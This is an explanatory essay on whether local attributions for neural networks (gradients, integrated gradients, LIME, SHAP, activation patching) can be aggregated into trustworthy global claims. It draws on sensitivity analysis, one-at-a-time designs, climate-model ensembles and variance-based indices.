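# Can local explanations of neural networks be aggregated into trustworthy global claims about behaviour?

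## What does a local explanation say, and what does a global claim assert?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of internal settings, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so researchers have built methods for explaining a network's outputs after the fact. Most of these methods produce local explanations, which account for the output at one input or close to it. An applicant refused a loan by a bank's model wants a local explanation of that decision, while the bank's regulator wants a global claim, a statement about how the model treats applicants in general. Researchers commonly arrive at global claims by computing local explanations for many inputs and pooling them. Engineers and climate scientists took a similar step with their simulation models decades ago, and their methods, known as sensitivity analysis,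 are directly relevant to when this step is sound.

Let f be the network, x = (x₁, …, x_d) an input with d features, and f(x) a single output number. In a language model, which predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), f(x) might be the score of one particular next token. The input distribution p gives the probability of each input in the setting at issue, such as the questions that customers put to a support chatbot. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation as a simple model that approximates f well inside a small ball around one input, and a global explanation as a simple model that does so over the whole region where people intend to use f. Many methods return scores instead of an approximating model, but their local and global explanations also differ in how much of the input space they cover.

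### Explaining one input

The gradient is the oldest local explanation and takes the least computation. For each feature, it gives the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, the exact rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes by a tiny amount. It does not cover larger changes, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output rose from 0 to 1 only because x moved from 0 to 2.

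Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a reference input x′, the baseline, to the input of interest:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), so they divide up the whole difference between the two outputs. The division depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives ½. From (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both answers are valid because each compares the input with a different alternative. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method is the only one of its family with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points to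 counterexamples and supplies other sets of axioms that do identify the method uniquely, but no set of axioms determines which baseline to use.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the network's internals. For a text, LIME deletes random subsets of the words, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear model that uses only a few words to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model's weights are the explanation. Applied to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, LIME put weight on "Posting" and "Host", words from the message headers with no bearing on religion. They also warned that an explanation that is faithful near one input may not be faithful elsewhere, since a feature that matters globally may not matter near a given input,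 and vice versa.

A SHAP value, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is a feature's share of one prediction, averaged over all orders in which features could be revealed. In the x₁x₂ example, with zero standing in for a hidden feature, whichever feature comes first adds nothing and whichever comes second adds 1, so each ends up with ½. In general the shares add up to the gap between this prediction and the model's average prediction. (There are two standard ways of handling the features still hidden, and they can give different scores.)

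Activation patching tests the network's internal components instead of its inputs. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the output of one layer with the saved values. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carries information about which landmark is in question. A layer that encodes only that the sentence is English would hold the same values in both runs, so finding it would require patching from a different prompt, such as an Italian version of the Colosseum one. Copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether they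 are sufficient to restore it, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary for it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results can also change with which score the experimenter tracks and how they corrupt the prompt.

A probe reads activations without altering them. Researchers collect the activations h(x) at some layer for inputs with known labels, such as true and false sentences, and fit weights w and an offset b so that w·h(x) + b is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. The probe's output for a new input is this number, often rescaled to a probability. It indicates which side of a boundary learned from other inputs the activations fall on. Determining whether the network itself uses the labelled property requires an intervention, such as patching.

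One such explanation may reveal little about f, according to a study of models of tabular data by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. Suppose an auditor knows only that f belongs to some class of functions. Learning the value f(x₀) rules out some members of the class, and learning the explanation at x₀ may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it leaves a less complex class than the value alone leaves, where complexity (Rademacher complexity) measures how well a class can fit random noise. A gradient is not informative about a function known only to be differentiable, because one can bend such a function within a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ to give it any slope there and leave it unchanged everywhere else. SHAP values are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients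 become informative once the auditor also knows that slopes and curvature are small, or that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Trained networks are not arbitrary differentiable functions, but anyone who relies on this when pooling explanations needs to say what regularity the network has. A thousand gradients fix the slope at only a thousand points, and what happens between them depends on that regularity.

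### What pooling discards

Attributions for many inputs form a table with one row per input and one column per feature or component. Each method of pooling condenses this table and loses some information.

When a column of scores is averaged, positive and negative scores can cancel. The word "not" lowers a review's sentiment score in "not good" and raises it in "not bad", so its average may be near zero even in a model that depends on it heavily. The Morris method, a standard screening technique in sensitivity analysis, has the same problem because it averages the effects of single steps taken from many starting points. *A Comparison of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Explainable AI* (van Stein, Raponi and colleagues, 2022) explains that the revised version averages absolute values to avoid this cancellation.

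The mean absolute value keeps such features visible but discards the direction of their effects. It also combines how large an effect is with how often it occurs. A feature that scores 0.01 on every input has the same mean absolute value as one that scores 10 on one input in a thousand and zero on the rest, though the two are very different for most safety purposes. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in a model of mortality risk trained on 14,407 people. Many medical measurements had low average importance but greatly raised the predicted risk for a small share of people. They suggested plotting every person's score as a dot instead of reporting one bar per feature.

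Clustering groups rows with similar explanations. In the mortality model, it produced groups of people at similar risk for similar reasons. This preserves differences in how a model may work on different kinds of input, which a single average hides. But a summary of each cluster still loses the variation inside it, and a pattern that appears in five rows out of a million will usually be lost in a larger group. There is some evidence that even coarse grouping helps. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) compared phrases pooled over a whole dataset with phrases pooled separately for each dialogue act (the function of an utterance, such as a request). The separately pooled phrases were more relevant to individual predictions in every setting tested.

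Another approach is to show people a few well-chosen examples. Ribeiro and colleagues pick a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible without repetition. A reader of ten such explanations gets a sense of the model's range but can't tell what share of all inputs each one represents. Pooling can also combine rules instead of numbers. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) merges many local rules about a language model's verdicts into a single graph, with a verification step.

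### Five kinds of global claim

Whether this kind of loss matters depends on the claim the pooled result has to support. Five kinds of claim recur in work on neural networks. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of claim | Content | Example for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There are inputs on which the model relies on this feature or does this | For some medical question, changing only the patient's sex changes the recommended drug |
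| Ranking | This input or component matters more than that one over the distribution | When the model sorts complaints by urgency, the description of the fault matters more than the customer's name |
| Irrelevance | One can fix or remove this input or component without changing the output appreciably | Removing the customer's name never moves the probability of "urgent" by more than one percentage point |
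| Mechanism | The model performs this task by means of these components | The model recalls a landmark's city by means of twenty named components |
| Rate | This behaviour occurs on at most a stated fraction of inputs | The model reveals its confidential instructions in at most one conversation in 100,000 |

One example is enough to prove an existence claim, such as the claim that a patient's sex sometimes changes which drug a model recommends. If the model recommends a different drug when only the patient's sex in a medical question is changed, the claim is true. Attributions can help find such a question, but the proof is the pair of runs. A thousand questions without a change would not refute the claim, since another question could still produce one.

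Under a strict irrelevance claim, replacing xᵢ changes f by no more than some tolerance ε for every input in the region. A single counterexample refutes the claim, but testing a finite set of inputs can't prove it unless the set covers the whole region or some assumption about f connects the tested inputs to the rest. Testing every text input is impossible in practice, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. Analysts therefore either make an assumption, such as a limit on how steep f can be, or make a weaker claim that they can test on a random sample, about the average change or about all but a small share of inputs.

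Ranking and rate claims are statistical claims about quantities averaged over p, so the inputs have to be sampled from p and the estimate needs a margin of error. Prompts that a tester picked because they looked interesting don't support either kind of claim. A ranking claim also needs a stated measure of importance. The two features above tie at 0.01 on mean absolute value, but by largest effect one is a thousand times more important than the other.

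Mechanism claims require the most evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which changes components one at a time to see which seem involved, from confirmatory patching, which replaces everything outside the proposed circuit at once to check that the behaviour survives. The confirmatory test needs a wide range of prompts that vary every quantity in the hypothesis. Even a success shows only that the circuit is sufficient, and a smaller one might be too. A mechanism claim therefore includes the claim that the rest of the network is irrelevant, and it has the same difficulties as any irrelevance claim. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results don't establish how the model behaves outside the distribution of prompts used.

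### The view from sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, called factors. The system is usually a computer model, such as one that calculates river flow from rainfall and soil properties. According to *The future of sensitivity analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, 2021), the field grew out of the statistical design of experiments and took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers made mathematical modelling widespread. Practitioners distinguish local analysis, which examines the model around one nominal point (often by changing one factor at a time), from global analysis, which varies all the factors together over their ranges and treats them as random variables.

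Local and global analyses partly overlap. One family of global methods computes local sensitivities at many base points and averages them, which is also what people do when they pool attributions. Razavi and colleagues caution that the result depends on the choice of base points, the size of the perturbation and the kind of average. They add that analysts generally overlook the size of the perturbation, though its effect can be profound.

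The field's two main aims are to identify the most important inputs (factor prioritization) and to identify inputs that can be held constant without consequence (factor fixing). These correspond to ranking claims and irrelevance claims, respectively. They require different measures because an input may explain little of the output's variance on its own (a low first-order index) but a good deal through its interactions with other inputs (a high total index).

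Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, argue that interpreting a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis. They describe machine learning as a chain of functions, from the settings of the training procedure through the trained model to its explanation, and observe that every interpretation method measures how the output of one of these functions responds to its inputs. The parallels they list support this view. Sensitivity analysts use a method dating back to 1948 to split a function into contributions from single inputs, pairs and larger groups, and machine-learning researchers later redeveloped parts of it under other names. Both fields took up Shapley values. Ablation studies of training settings closely resemble one-at-a-time designs, and sensitivity analysts have studied the grouping of inputs,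 a recent topic in machine learning, for decades.

Scholbeck and colleagues argue that sensitivity analysts first decide what "important" should mean for their purpose and then pick a measure that fits. In machine learning, they complain, the choice of method often determines what "important" means, and scores from different methods are frequently not comparable.

The analogy is imperfect. Analysts of physical models can usually set each factor freely, but the features of a trained model tend to depend on one another, so varying them independently produces inputs unlike the training data. This dependence may also mean that the split into separate contributions is no longer unique. Scholbeck and colleagues consider the reply that the model's output on a strange input is still its true output. That reply seems right for an existence claim about an input that an attacker could type. But for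 a claim about the distribution p, inputs that p practically never produces carry no weight, so an average that includes many of them measures something else. As a partial remedy, they mention computing derivatives only where training data are dense.

Local explanations are harder to interpret and aggregate for language models. Tokens are discrete, so gradients are taken with respect to a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and most points in the embedding space correspond to no token. The meaning of an input position also changes between runs. Soil porosity is the same variable in every run of a river model, but the third token of a prompt may be a name in one text and a comma in another. A ranking of importance across prompts therefore requires features that keep their meaning, such as the presence of a negation, or internal components, which stay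 in place but take only the values that some input produces. Language models also have many more inputs. Van Stein and colleagues noted that most earlier comparisons of sensitivity methods used fewer than five inputs, while a single page of text contains hundreds of tokens, each represented by hundreds or thousands of numbers.

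## What did climate modellers and engineers learn from changing one input at a time?

Analysts usually test a simulation model by changing one factor at a time. They first run the model with every factor at its nominal value, normally the best guess. Then they move one factor to the top and bottom of its range, record how far the output shifts, and return the factor to its nominal value before moving the next. With k factors, this one-at-a-time design takes 2k + 1 runs and gives a simple measure of each factor's influence. A gradient uses the same design with a tiny step. Deleting each word of a prompt in turn and switching off one component of a network while the others stay on are also one-at-a-time designs.

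The design is attractive because any change in output must come from the one factor that moved. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, suggest further reasons for its popularity. Many modellers lack the statistical training that global methods require, and they copy the methods they find in highly cited papers. Moving many factors together is also more likely to crash a model, though Saltelli and colleagues count this as an advantage because crashes expose bugs. Varying every uncertain input may also produce an awkwardly wide range of outcomes, and a client who commissioned a cost-benefit study may not want to hear that both large losses and large gains are possible. In a preprint with the same title, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) add that modellers often trust their baseline and don't like to move far from it.

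Statisticians had long known the weakness of changing one input at a time. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces the alternative to Ronald Fisher's work on experiments in the 1920s and 1930s and to the factorial designs that spread in the 1950s, in which experimenters test combinations of several factors, each set at several levels. Only combinations can reveal an interaction between factors. If a cellar has two pumps and either can keep it dry, the floor stays dry when the owner switches off just the first pump or just the second. An analyst who relied on these two runs would report that neither pump matters and might approve removing both. Tarantola and colleagues describe this kind of mistake, failing to identify an influential factor, as the characteristic risk of one-at-a-time and derivative-based analysis.

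### A sphere inside a cube

Modellers kept using the design anyway, so Saltelli and Annoni (2010) offered a geometric argument against it in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If each factor's range is scaled to length 1, all the combinations of three factors fill a cube with the nominal point at its centre. Moving one factor by ½ from the centre in either direction leads to the middle of a face. These six points lie on the sphere of radius ½ that touches the faces, and smaller moves stay inside it. The corners, where all three factors are at an extreme, are about 0.87 from the centre, well outside the sphere.

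In k dimensions the sphere fills this share of the cube:

π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is 79% for two factors, 52% for three, 16% for five, 0.25% for ten and about one part in 40 million for twenty. Saltelli and colleagues point out that even these figures overstate the design's coverage, because its points lie only on a cross of k lines through the sphere's centre.

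In a popular summary, Saltelli (2016) overstated the ten-factor result by likening it to "a state of total blindness" about what the model does. Any finite set of runs has zero volume, and 21 points scattered at random through ten dimensions would also leave nearly all of the cube unvisited. The figure is more informative about typical inputs. A combination of ten factors drawn uniformly from the cube has a one in 400 chance of lying as close to the nominal point as the one-at-a-time runs do. The point does not depend on a uniform distribution. If ten independent factors each follow a bell curve, about 95% of random draws lie more than two standard deviations from the centre, although each factor on its own is usually within two. A one-at-a-time design therefore tests the model with every factor but one at its nominal value, a condition that is rare in use.

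Whether this matters depends on the model. In a linear model, f(x) = a + b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k, changing xᵢ has the same effect whatever the values of the other factors, so k + 1 runs are enough to find all the coefficients. With ten factors, 11 runs let us calculate the output at all 1,024 corners of the cube. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge this exception. One-at-a-time runs can also be enough when f is a sum of separate curves, one per factor. With enough runs, we can trace each curve, however bent, and add the curves to get the right output everywhere. But one-at-a-time runs can't confirm that a model has this form, because interactions show up only when two or more factors change together.

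Pooled gradients with respect to a neural network's inputs, like the Morris method, start from many base points, so they avoid the worst of the geometric objection if those points come from the distribution that the claim is about. Pooled ablations of single components do not avoid it, because they vary the prompt but never switch off more than one component at a time. Suppose a researcher switches off each of 100 components singly, on a thousand prompts. Every run still has 99 components working. The claim that a circuit of 20 components performs the task is about a run with the other 80 switched off, which is one of about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and adding prompts does not test that combination. Confirmatory patching, which replaces all 80 at once, tests the claim directly.

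### How common the practice is

Saltelli and colleagues also measured how widely researchers rely on changing one input at a time. They searched the Scopus database for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 with "sensitivity analysis", "uncertainty" and "model" or "modelling" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found about 6,000. They took the 20 most cited from each of 19 subject areas, reasoning that other researchers treat such papers as a guide to good practice. They read 324 papers and discarded 44 that contained no relevant analysis or varied only one factor. For the remaining 280, they recorded whether the researchers varied factors singly or together, whether the paper was mainly about a method or a model, and whether the model was linear.

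The two versions of the review contain several headline percentages, which have different denominators.

| Share | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | One-at-a-time sensitivity analyses | All reviewed papers |
| 42% | One-at-a-time sensitivity analyses | Sensitivity analyses of a clear type |
| 20% | One-at-a-time analyses of a model known to be nonlinear (57 papers) | All 280 papers |
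| 37% | The same 57 papers | The 155 papers with a clear method and clear linearity |
| 65% | The same 57 papers plus 125 unclear ones | All 280 papers |

According to the published abstract, 42% of papers fail to explore the input space properly. In the body of the paper, the share is 34%, with another 41% using global methods and 25% using an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. In the preprint, Saltelli and colleagues compare the 42% with 58% for global methods, so the 42% must leave out the unclear cases. It also matches their counts by subject of 215 one-at-a-time analyses and 297 global ones, although they counted a paper once for every subject it belongs to.

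The 57 papers are the strongest evidence of error because each changed one factor at a time in a model known to be nonlinear. In their published conclusion, Saltelli and colleagues write that up to 65% of the papers rest on inadequate methods, but more than two-thirds of those were counted only because the reviewers could not identify the method or tell whether the model was linear. The word "false" in the title also goes beyond the evidence. The reviewers scored the design of each analysis but did not repeat it with a global method, so nobody knows how many of the rankings would have changed. Still, only 7% of the papers concerned a clearly linear model, so the exception for linear models can excuse few of them.

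The share of the papers that used global methods varied by field, from about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology to more than 70% in immunology and microbiology. Tarantola and colleagues later surveyed 16,513 documents on sensitivity analysis and found that roughly a fifth used global methods. That survey relied on search terms, so it probably missed papers that used a simple global method without calling it one.

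Some of the reviewed papers also used one-at-a-time runs to state how uncertain a forecast is, taking the highest and lowest outputs from the single changes as the limits of the range. This ignores what happens when several factors reach their extremes together, which climate modellers had already found can matter a lot.

### Adding up single changes in a climate model

General circulation models simulate the atmosphere on a grid whose cells are typically hundreds of kilometres wide. Clouds are smaller than a cell, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas. Observations do not determine the values of some parameters in these formulas, such as the humidity at which clouds form. Different plausible values give the model a different climate sensitivity, which is the eventual rise in global mean temperature after carbon dioxide concentration doubles.

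In 2004 James Murphy and colleagues, most of them at the Hadley Centre of Britain's Met Office, published an estimate of the resulting range. Experts picked 29 of the roughly 100 parameters in the centre's atmospheric model. The team changed these one at a time, which gave 53 versions including the standard model. They ran each version with present-day and with doubled carbon dioxide, then estimated the effect of combined changes by adding up the effects of the individual ones.

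The quantity they added up was the feedback parameter, λ, which is the extra heat that the planet sheds to space for each degree of warming. If doubled carbon dioxide traps Q watts per square metre, the planet warms until the extra heat it sheds equals Q. The warming is therefore ΔT = Q/λ. With Q at about 3.7 and λ at about 1.1, as in the standard version of the model, this comes to 3.4 °C. The statistician Jonathan Rougier (2004), in a *Brief Communication Arising* on the paper, wrote out the approximation, which in simplified notation is:

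μ(x) = α + Σⱼ βⱼ (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the standard value of parameter j, and the slope βⱼ can differ above and below that value. The formula adds up one bent line per parameter, so it is exact only if the parameters do not interact. Rougier remarked that this restriction was unnecessary, since statisticians had emulators, which are more flexible stand-ins for models that take a lot of computation to run.

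Murphy and colleagues used the formula to predict the results of four million random combinations. They gave more weight to combinations they expected to reproduce today's climate well, and arrived at a 5 to 95% range of 2.4 to 5.4 °C. Because parameters might interact, they also ran 13 versions with several parameters changed at once, found a standard error of about 0.15 in the predicted λ, and widened their distribution to match. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, describes this as a simple allowance for nonlinear interactions. The allowance treated the error as equally large for all combinations and as likely to be positive as negative. However, the 13 versions all had sensitivities between 3.1 and 4.9 °C, so they could not show whether this was true of more extreme versions.

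For *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases* (2005), Stainforth, Aina and colleagues ran many combinations of parameter values on computers lent by members of the public. More than 90,000 people had registered with their project, climateprediction.net. Each participant's computer ran a version of the Hadley Centre model in its idle time and simulated 45 years of climate. The team chose six parameters that affect clouds and rain, and allowed three values for five of them and two for the sixth. This gives 486 possible versions of the model, and changing one parameter at a time would cover 12 of them.

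They analysed 2,578 simulations. After merging duplicates, removing unstable runs and averaging runs that differed only in their starting conditions, they had 414 model versions. They set aside six that cooled when carbon dioxide doubled, an artefact of the model's simplified ocean. In the others, climate sensitivity ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 K (a difference of 1 kelvin, K, equals 1°C).

The gap between 11.5 K and 5.4 K doesn't show that the one-at-a-time study missed half the range, because the two numbers measure different things. The 5.4 K figure is the upper end of a 90% probability range that accounts for the fit to observations, while 11.5 K is the unweighted result from the single most extreme version. Most versions clustered around the standard 3.4 K, and only 4.2% exceeded 8 K. A fair test compares the additive prediction with the simulated result for the same version, which Stainforth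 and colleagues also did.

For each version with several changed parameters, Stainforth and colleagues added up the changes in λ that each parameter had produced on its own and converted the total into a predicted sensitivity. They report that the predictions gave some insight but were systematically too low. More than 20% of the predictions missed the simulated value by over two standard errors, whereas noise alone would cause about 5% to miss by that much. They concluded that robust probability estimates appear to need large ensembles in which several parameters change at once.

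Because ΔT = Q/λ, such errors in λ have a larger effect when the predicted warming is high. A small error in λ changes the predicted warming by about ΔT²/Q times that error, so the effect grows with the square of the warming. The error of 0.15 that Murphy and colleagues found turns a prediction of 3.4 K into a range from 3.0 to 3.9 K at λ = 1.1, and a prediction of 7.4 K into a range from 5.7 to 10.6 K at λ = 0.5. Adding more parameters also increases the error in λ, because random variation in the simulated weather makes each single-parameter estimate somewhat uncertain and these uncertainties accumulate in the sum.

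The same relation means that parameters can interact in their effect on temperature even if their effects on λ add up exactly. Suppose two changes each lower λ by 0.3. Either one alone takes λ from 1.1 to 0.8 and the warming from 3.4 to 4.6 K. Together they bring λ down to 0.5 and the warming up to 7.4 K, while adding their separate increases to the original 3.4 K would give only about 6 K. Whether two factors interact therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure the output. Anyone explaining a language model also has to choose a scale, since an attribution can refer to the model's raw score for a token or to the probability computed from it, and effects that add up on one scale generally do not on the other.

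Interactions probably account for the most extreme versions, those with sensitivities above 8 K. None of these remained when Stainforth and colleagues left out all versions with a changed entrainment coefficient, which controls how readily rising air in a convective cloud mixes with its surroundings. Yet low entrainment alone gave a sensitivity of only about 7 K, the most extreme result from any single change that Murphy and colleagues tried. The versions above 8 K therefore seem to have needed some other change as well.

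Stainforth and colleagues could not rule out the high-sensitivity versions, because these matched the observed annual average climate about as well as other leading models did. This does not show that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the real planet by 11 K. Later researchers applied stricter tests to the same simulations. According to the IPCC, Piani and colleagues (2005) derived a 5 to 95% range of 2.2 to 6.8 °C from the statistical relation between climate sensitivity and several observable features of today's climate. Knutti and colleagues (2006) found that most of the high-sensitivity versions exaggerate the temperature difference between the seasons, and estimated a range of 1.5 to 6.4 °C. Both ranges depend on a single climate model and do not account for errors in its basic structure.

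These later ranges are fairly close to the 2.4 to 5.4 °C that Murphy and colleagues obtained by addition, although their upper ends are 1.0 to 1.4 °C higher. The studies also differ in their parameters and in how they use observations, so addition may not account for the whole gap. But the comparison suggests that adding up the effects of single changes can estimate most of a distribution reasonably well and still fail in the tail, where several changes reinforce one another. The test by Stainforth and colleagues does not depend on how the real climate behaves, because it compares the model's response to combined changes with a prediction of that response. Researchers who add up the effects of single components in a neural network can run the same check by choosing combinations at random, predicting each result by addition, and then running the network to see how far off the predictions are.

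## How do interactions between inputs escape local scores?

Additive predictions go wrong when inputs interact, and a local score can completely miss an input that acts only through interactions. Three inputs are enough to show how:

f(X) = X₁ + X₂X₃

Suppose the inputs are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An analyst who uses the mean values as a baseline starts at the origin, where all three inputs are 0. The slope of f there is 1 for X₁ but 0 for X₂ and X₃, because the slope for each of those two equals the value of the other. Moving X₂ from 0 to 5 while X₃ stays at 0 doesn't change the output either, because their product is still 0. The gradient and the one-at-a-time design would both suggest that X₂ and X₃ have no effect, yet moving both of them from 0 to 2 raises the output by 4.

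### Splitting the variance

To measure influence over a whole distribution, sensitivity analysts work out how much each input contributes to the variance of the output, the average squared distance between the output and its mean. Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, trace the 1948 method of splitting up a function to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, and its use in numerical integration to Ilya Sobol in 1969. Any function of d independent inputs (with finite variance) becomes a sum:

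f(X) = f₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(X₁, …, X_d)

The constant f₀ is the average output. We find fᵢ at a given value of Xᵢ by holding Xᵢ there, averaging the output over all the other inputs, and subtracting f₀. We find fᵢⱼ by holding both Xᵢ and Xⱼ, averaging the output over the rest, and subtracting f₀, fᵢ and fⱼ, which leaves only the pair's joint effect. Larger groups follow the same pattern. Because the inputs are independent, each term after f₀ averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Different terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the output.

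In the example, f₀ is 0 and f₁ is X₁. If we hold X₂ at 5, the average of 5X₃ is 0. The average is also 0 for every other value of X₂, so f₂ is 0 everywhere, and f₃ is 0 for the same reason. The only other nonzero term is f₂₃ = X₂X₃. X₁ and X₂X₃ each have variance 1, so the output variance is 2.

The first-order index is the share of output variance that one input explains on its own:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | Xᵢ]) / Var(f)

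Here E[f | Xᵢ] is the average output when Xᵢ is known and everything else varies. The numerator measures how much this average varies as Xᵢ changes. It also equals the expected drop in output variance from learning Xᵢ.

The total index also includes every interaction in which the input takes part:

Tᵢ = E[Var(f | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(f)

X₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except Xᵢ. We hold these at some combination of values, let Xᵢ vary, and record the variance of the output. Averaging this variance over many combinations gives the numerator, which is the variance that would remain on average if we knew every input except Xᵢ.

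| Input | Slope at the origin | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.5, and the interaction between X₂ and X₃ accounts for the other half of the variance. The total indices add up to 1.5 because they count this interaction twice, once for each input. An analyst who fixed X₂ because its first-order index is zero would remove half of the output's variance.

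One-at-a-time changes can reveal interactions if they start from enough different places. Suppose we draw a point X at random, replace only Xᵢ with a fresh random value, and square the change in the output. The average of these squares, divided by 2Var(f), is exactly the total index of Xᵢ. For X₂, the change is X₃ times the difference between two independent draws of X₂. Its average square is 2, so the total index is 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5. The analysis at the origin failed because it used a single base point, where the interaction vanishes. Without the squaring, the changes would cancel on average however many base points we used, as signed attributions can.

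The indices also depend on the input distribution. If X₂ and X₃ have mean 3 instead of 0, with the same variance, their product mostly behaves like a sum. Writing X₂ = 3 + U and X₃ = 3 + V gives X₂X₃ = 9 + 3U + 3V + UV. The last three terms have variances of 9, 9 and 1, and X₁ adds 1, for a total of 20. The interaction now accounts for 5% of the variance, while X₂ and X₃ explain 45% each on their own. The claim that X₂ matters only in combination with X₃ is therefore true only for the original distribution, even though f is the same function in both cases.

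### When either input is enough

Local scores can also miss redundancy between inputs. An OR function of two inputs equals 0 if both are 0, and 1 otherwise. When both are 1, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Starting from two zeros, adding the individual effects overestimates the joint effect. Each input raises the output by 1 on its own, so addition predicts 2 for the pair, while the true value is 1. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) describes how the first case could arise with a photograph of a face. Covering either one eye or the mouth may barely lower a network's score, while covering both may lower it substantially.

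SHAP does assign credit to both inputs of an OR function. At the input (1, 1), with hidden features set to 0, whichever input is revealed first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives ½ on average. The product x₁x₂ has the same SHAP values at (1, 1), even though its output drops to 0 if either input is missing. Suppose one bank approves loans to people with a steady income or a large deposit, and another requires both. A customer who has both would see the same SHAP values at either bank, and could not tell from them whether they would still qualify for the loan after spending the deposit.

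For an OR function of two fair coin flips, each input alone explains a third of the output's variance and the interaction explains the remaining third. If each input is 1 in 99% of cases, as with two reliable pumps, each input alone explains only about 1% and the interaction explains 98%. The output is 0 only when both pumps fail. Backup systems are meant to work this way, so first-order indices, which measure only what each input explains alone, are particularly misleading for them.

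### How far a network is from additive

A function of d inputs has 2ᵈ − 1 variance terms, which is too many to list for most networks. The mean dimension summarises them in one number. It is the average size of the groups, with each group weighted by its share of the variance:

ν = Σᵤ |u| Vᵤ / Var(f) = Σᵢ Tᵢ

Here u is a group of inputs, |u| is the number of inputs in it, and Vᵤ is the variance of the group's term. The two sums are equal because a group of three inputs counts towards three total indices. The worked function has half its variance in a single input and half in a pair, so its mean dimension is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. An additive function has a mean dimension of 1, and a product of d inputs that each average zero has a mean dimension of d.

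The mean dimension ν also limits how misleading an additive summary can be. All the variance outside the single-input terms belongs to groups of two or more inputs, so single inputs must explain a fraction of at least 2 − ν of the total variance. This lower bound is 90% at ν = 1.1 and falls to zero at ν = 2, beyond which it provides no guarantee.

Hoyt and Owen made an early measurement on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, with 98.5% accuracy on new images. The network computes a score for each of the ten digits, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Across 13 ways of drawing the pixels at random, the mean dimension of the scores before softmax was between 1.35 and 1.92. Single pixels must therefore explain at least 65% of the variance in the most additive case and at least 8% in the least additive one. Interactions among many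 pixels contributed little in every case, since even a mean dimension of 1.92 leaves less than 1% of the variance for groups of 100 or more pixels.

The probabilities were much less additive than the raw scores. When the pixels came from images of the same digit as the output, the mean dimension was between 2.88 and 4.20, and with pixels from other digits it reached 36. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products, so effects that nearly add up in the raw scores don't add up in the probabilities. All of these figures come from pixels drawn independently, which produces speckled images unlike real handwriting. The results before softmax hardly changed across the 13 ways of drawing pixels, which is somewhat reassuring, but none of them produces realistic digits.

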